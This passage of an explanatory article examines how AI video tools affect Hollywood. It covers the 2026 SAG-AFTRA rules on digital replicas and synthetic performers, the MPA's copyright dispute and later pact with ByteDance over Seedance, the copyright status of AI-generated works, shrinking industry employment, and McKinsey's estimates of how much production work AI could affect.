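Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told The New York Times that no studio or streaming service bound by the union's contracts could have made the Cruise–Pitt fight without the "specific, informed consent" of both men. His main concern was that even people who meant no harm could violate somebody's right to control the use of their face and voice. The contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so the union cannot use them against an individual who makes such a clip at home.

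The actors' new agreement runs from July 2026 to June 2030. It treats digital replicas, which are copies of real performers, differently from "Synthetics", which are AI-generated characters that look human but don't resemble any particular person. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the rules for both.

Studios no longer need to scan an actor's body to make a replica, because they can build one from footage shot for the film. The new agreement gives actors the same protection either way. If a studio uses a replica it didn't make, such as one the actor already had, it must pay at least the daily minimum, plus residuals (payments for later showings) if a live performance would earn them. During a strike, producers can't use replicas in place of actors who have the right to refuse work. From July 2027, new productions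 will also need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica.

The rules on Synthetics are the most relevant to Reese's claim about jobs. Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and say they do not intend to cast a Synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that value by comparison with what a digital replica could do. They must also notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. If they break the rules, the union can seek damages greater than the wages an actor would have earned.

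Much depends on how "significant additional value" is interpreted. A producer might argue that saving $5 million on actors adds value to the film because the money pays for a better final battle. The union would presumably answer that the phrase refers to what appears on the screen. An arbitrator may eventually have to choose between these interpretations.

The definition of a Synthetic also leaves a gap, because it covers only characters without a human voice. A studio that hired actors only for their voices, as the makers of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* did, could apparently generate all the faces and bodies without these rules applying. Its actors would work for days in a recording booth instead of weeks on a set.

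Actors also have weaker protection in vertical micro-dramas, short series made for phones, because American studios can negotiate pay for these freely. If the studios start making them on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask for talks. If those talks fail, the union may publish advice for actors who negotiate their own terms.

Screen Daily reported that 91.4% of voting members approved the agreement, on a turnout of 19.3%. Crabtree-Ireland said its rules would keep synthetic performers the exception, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. That seems likely at the big studios until 2030, though producers have said only what they "intend" to do.

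Directors ratified their own four-year contract in June. Their union's president is Christopher Nolan, whom Reese had used as his example of rare talent. In the Directors Guild of America's *DGA Membership Ratifies New Contract by Overwhelming Margin* (2026), Nolan and the guild's executive director said they had wanted to protect members during "a period of profound change". Set builders, camera crews and drivers belong to other unions, whose main contracts with the studios expire in 2027.

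### The studios against ByteDance

The studios' dispute with ByteDance was mostly about copyright. Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter on February 13, accusing ByteDance of supplying Seedance with a "pirated library" of its characters. Paramount, Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony also sent letters. The Motion Picture Association (MPA) followed on February 20 with its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

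ByteDance had promised to stop its users from infringing copyright. In a reply quoted by ArcaMax, the MPA said ByteDance itself was responsible because it had trained the model on studio films without permission. A filter that stops users from generating Iron Man can't undo that training.

ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) signed an agreement on August 17 to strengthen safeguards on Seedance and on ByteDance's image generator, Seedream, Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reported. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) reported that the agreement applies to services including TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina, and that ByteDance had already put stronger protections into Seedance 2.5. TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual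 Property on TikTok* noted that the partners did not readily share the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict the safeguards are or whether the MPA gave up anything on training.

ByteDance must also defend a separate lawsuit alleging that it scraped YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). A ruling that developers need permission for training footage could make video models more expensive for everyone, including Reese's penniless newcomer.

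In February, TechRadar's *'This is unacceptable'* doubted that American organisations would have much influence over a Chinese company, but they turned out to have some. The August agreement restrains ByteDance and, through its filters, ByteDance's customers. However, somebody with an original story and invented characters can carry on much as before, because the safeguards protect the studios' property, not their employees' jobs.

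In its statement to TechRadar, SAG-AFTRA objected instead to the use of its members' voices and likenesses, which it said "undercuts the ability of human talent to earn a livelihood". Filters that block real faces address the complaint about likenesses, but they don't help an actor who loses a part to an invented face.

Beeban Kidron, a British film director who sits in the House of Lords, has called for a deal between AI companies and the creative industries. Such a deal could earn money for people whose work trained the models, but it would bind only the companies that signed it and wouldn't require anyone to hire a film crew.

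TheWrap suggested that the studios had a self-interested reason to respond quickly to the clip, because attacking ByteDance would "score them points" with writers and actors just before labour negotiations in which AI would be a major topic. ByteDance was also an easier target than OpenAI, with which the studios had business relationships, including a planned $1 billion investment by Disney. Most studios had complained about OpenAI's Sora in private. But one person familiar with the studios' thinking told TheWrap that their speed showed how much pressure actors and other talent had put on them.

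The timing fits TheWrap's explanation. The actors began negotiating that same month, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Writers, actors and directors had ratified their contracts by the end of June, and the MPA settled with ByteDance about seven weeks later. The timing may be a coincidence, since the MPA said it had been talking to ByteDance for months.

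Film companies' deals since then are better evidence of their attitude to AI. Netflix paid around $600 million for InterPositive, Ben Affleck's AI filmmaking company, and A24 announced a large investment from Google DeepMind, according to Fortune. These companies evidently accept the technology itself but want to control how it uses their films.

### Who owns what a computer makes

US copyright law gives studios a stronger reason to keep people involved. It protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court affirmed in March 2025. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that typing a prompt alone does not make the user the author of the result. A person can still own a script she wrote, and may own her selection and arrangement of generated shots, but others may be free to copy the shots themselves.

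A studio that used a program to write an entire screenplay would therefore probably own no copyright in the text. Studios make much of their money from sequels, toys and theme parks, which depend on owning the story and characters, so the cheap screenplay that frightened Reese could cost the studio a lot in lost income. The studio could reduce the risk by having a writer substantially rework the draft, but then it would have to pay the writer in full.

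The same rule applies to a person working alone, but she may care less about it. A newcomer who wants attention might be delighted if people copied her shots. The law doesn't stop her or a studio from making or releasing an AI film, though the studio has more to lose under the rule.

### Why Hollywood has been losing jobs

The American film and television industry was already shrinking when Robinson posted his clip. In April 2024, the Motion Picture Association's *The American Motion Picture and Television Industry* put the number of jobs the industry supports at 2.74 million. By May 2025, the association's figure was 2.32 million, 15% lower. Total wages had fallen by about 5%, from $242 billion to $229 billion.

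These figures are only a rough guide. "Supports" includes jobs at other businesses that depend on the industry. Both pages also give the same number of businesses, so the association may not have updated all its figures at the same time. The data may also cover the 2023 strikes. But Seedance 2.0 can't have caused a fall that came before its release, and AI video was too poor at the time to explain much of it.

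In its summary of the 2026 agreement, the Writers Guild of America also says, without blaming AI, that industry contraction has reduced the number of jobs. More members now rely on a program that extends their health insurance between jobs, which has strained the union's health fund.

Studios have been ordering less because they want profits more than growth. McKinsey reports a projection that American spending on original films and series will fall by 2% a year, not counting any effect of AI. Buyers are spending more on sports and existing programmes, which cost less or attract bigger audiences. Productions have also left California for places with better tax breaks, so a lighting technician in Los Angeles loses work even if the number of films stays the same.

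Mergers also contribute to the fear. Damon Lindelof, co-creator of the television series *Lost*, warned this spring that the planned merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery would hurt "thousands and thousands of Grips and Gaffers", along with drivers, decorators and caterers. His warning closely resembles Reese's, though Reese was talking about AI. TheWrap's *Doug Liman's AI Film Hit a Nerve in Hollywood* quotes Lindelof and mentions 1,000 layoffs at Disney that month.

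Some of those Disney cuts hit Marvel's visual development team, the artists who work out how characters and places will look. *Shawn Levy Is Sticking His Neck Out for AI, Too* (Redmond, 2026) quotes an anonymous former member of the team who said Disney planned to hire people back as freelancers, not replace them with AI as many people online had assumed. A former employee may not know everything about the company's plans, but the explanation is specific and believable, though little comfort to artists who have lost their salaries.

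Shawn Levy, who directed *Deadpool & Wolverine* from a script Reese co-wrote, was much calmer than Reese. He told *Variety* that he had not yet used AI "in any meaningful way" in his storytelling but was sure it would become part of his work. He thought filmmakers should embrace it if regulation was in place and the human creative voice still came first. Redmond, who had mocked the clip in February, agreed with Levy.

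Levy may be calmer partly because he is a successful director, who will probably decide how to use the new tools on his own films. A screenwriter has to worry that a studio will buy a tool instead of his next script. Levy's word "meaningful" is also vague enough to cover a fair amount of routine use.

### A film with real actors and artificial sets

*Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi* is a more useful test of how AI affects film jobs than the clip. Its director, Doug Liman, who directed Tom Cruise in *Edge of Tomorrow*, filmed Casey Affleck, Gal Gadot and Pete Davidson in real costumes and used AI to generate the scenery and lighting afterwards. According to TheWrap, the film employed 107 cast members, 100 people on the shoot and 54 other crew. That is fairly normal for an independent film and far more than one person at a computer.

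The shoot lasted only 20 days. Ryan Kavanaugh, one of the producers, said that AI had saved time without cutting jobs, and that everyone earned as much as they would have on a shoot of standard length. A lighting technician, for example, still worked with the director on the angle and strength of the light that the software would add. Kavanaugh had an interest in presenting the film as good for workers, both as a producer and as a co-founder of the company that supplied the AI tools.

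For people who work from film to film, shortening a shoot can amount to cutting jobs. If the same 100 people had worked on a 60-day shoot, the film would have provided 6,000 days of work instead of 2,000. The industry would need to make three films like Liman's to provide as much work as one conventional film. Kavanaugh says Liman's producers chose to pay for the missing days, but other producers may not.

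The savings also affect some workers more than others. Films without physical sets need fewer builders and craftspeople, and smaller camera and transport teams. TheWrap's reporter guessed that a good part of the budget went to Liman and his stars. So "over for us" would describe a carpenter's prospects fairly well, but not Affleck's.

Kavanaugh's strongest defence is that no studio would have made the film otherwise. The film cost $70 million, and he said it would have cost $300 million by ordinary methods because the script has 200 locations. If no studio would have made it, the carpenters lost nothing. But people were right to question the $300 million figure, since *Jurassic World Rebirth*, an effects-heavy dinosaur film, cost $180 million. A conventional producer would probably have cut most of the 200 locations and hired carpenters to build the rest.

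### How much of the work AI could affect

McKinsey estimates that AI could affect about $10 billion of American spending on original films and series in 2030, roughly 20% of the total. That figure covers all spending to which some form of AI might apply, so it is not a forecast of savings. Executives told McKinsey they saw potential for productivity gains of 5% to 10% this year, and only in particular uses.

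If AI made all of that $10 billion of work 5% to 10% cheaper, studios would save $500 million to $1 billion, or 1% to 2% of what they spend on original material. Five years of the decline that McKinsey reports would cut that spending by almost 10%. On these figures, ordinary cost-cutting is for now a much bigger threat to film workers than AI. AI would become the bigger threat if it could do half of the work it affects, but nobody in the industry has yet shown that it can.

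McKinsey interviewed only about 20 people, some of whom run AI companies, and did not estimate job losses. It considered changes within existing productions the most likely outcome, and was less sure that small studios and independent creators could compete with big studios. That ranking supports Reese's remark about cheaper screenplays more than his forecast.

Cheaper production doesn't have to mean fewer workers, because studios could spend the savings on more films or bigger ones. Computer-generated effects, for instance, encouraged them to make more elaborate films, and the average blockbuster budget has risen by 30% over the past two decades. Kevin Reilly, a former studio executive who now runs an AI company, told TheWrap that work "doesn't disappear, it shifts". But McKinsey expects most of the savings to go to distributors, since seven buyers account for 84% of American spending on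 content and can decide whether to make more films or keep the money.

Today's small gains may also be a poor guide to the 2030s. George Lucas's effects company, Industrial Light & Magic, had existed for nearly two decades before *Jurassic Park* changed how the whole industry made films. Studios may adopt AI faster than that, and the contracts protecting writers and actors expire in 2030.
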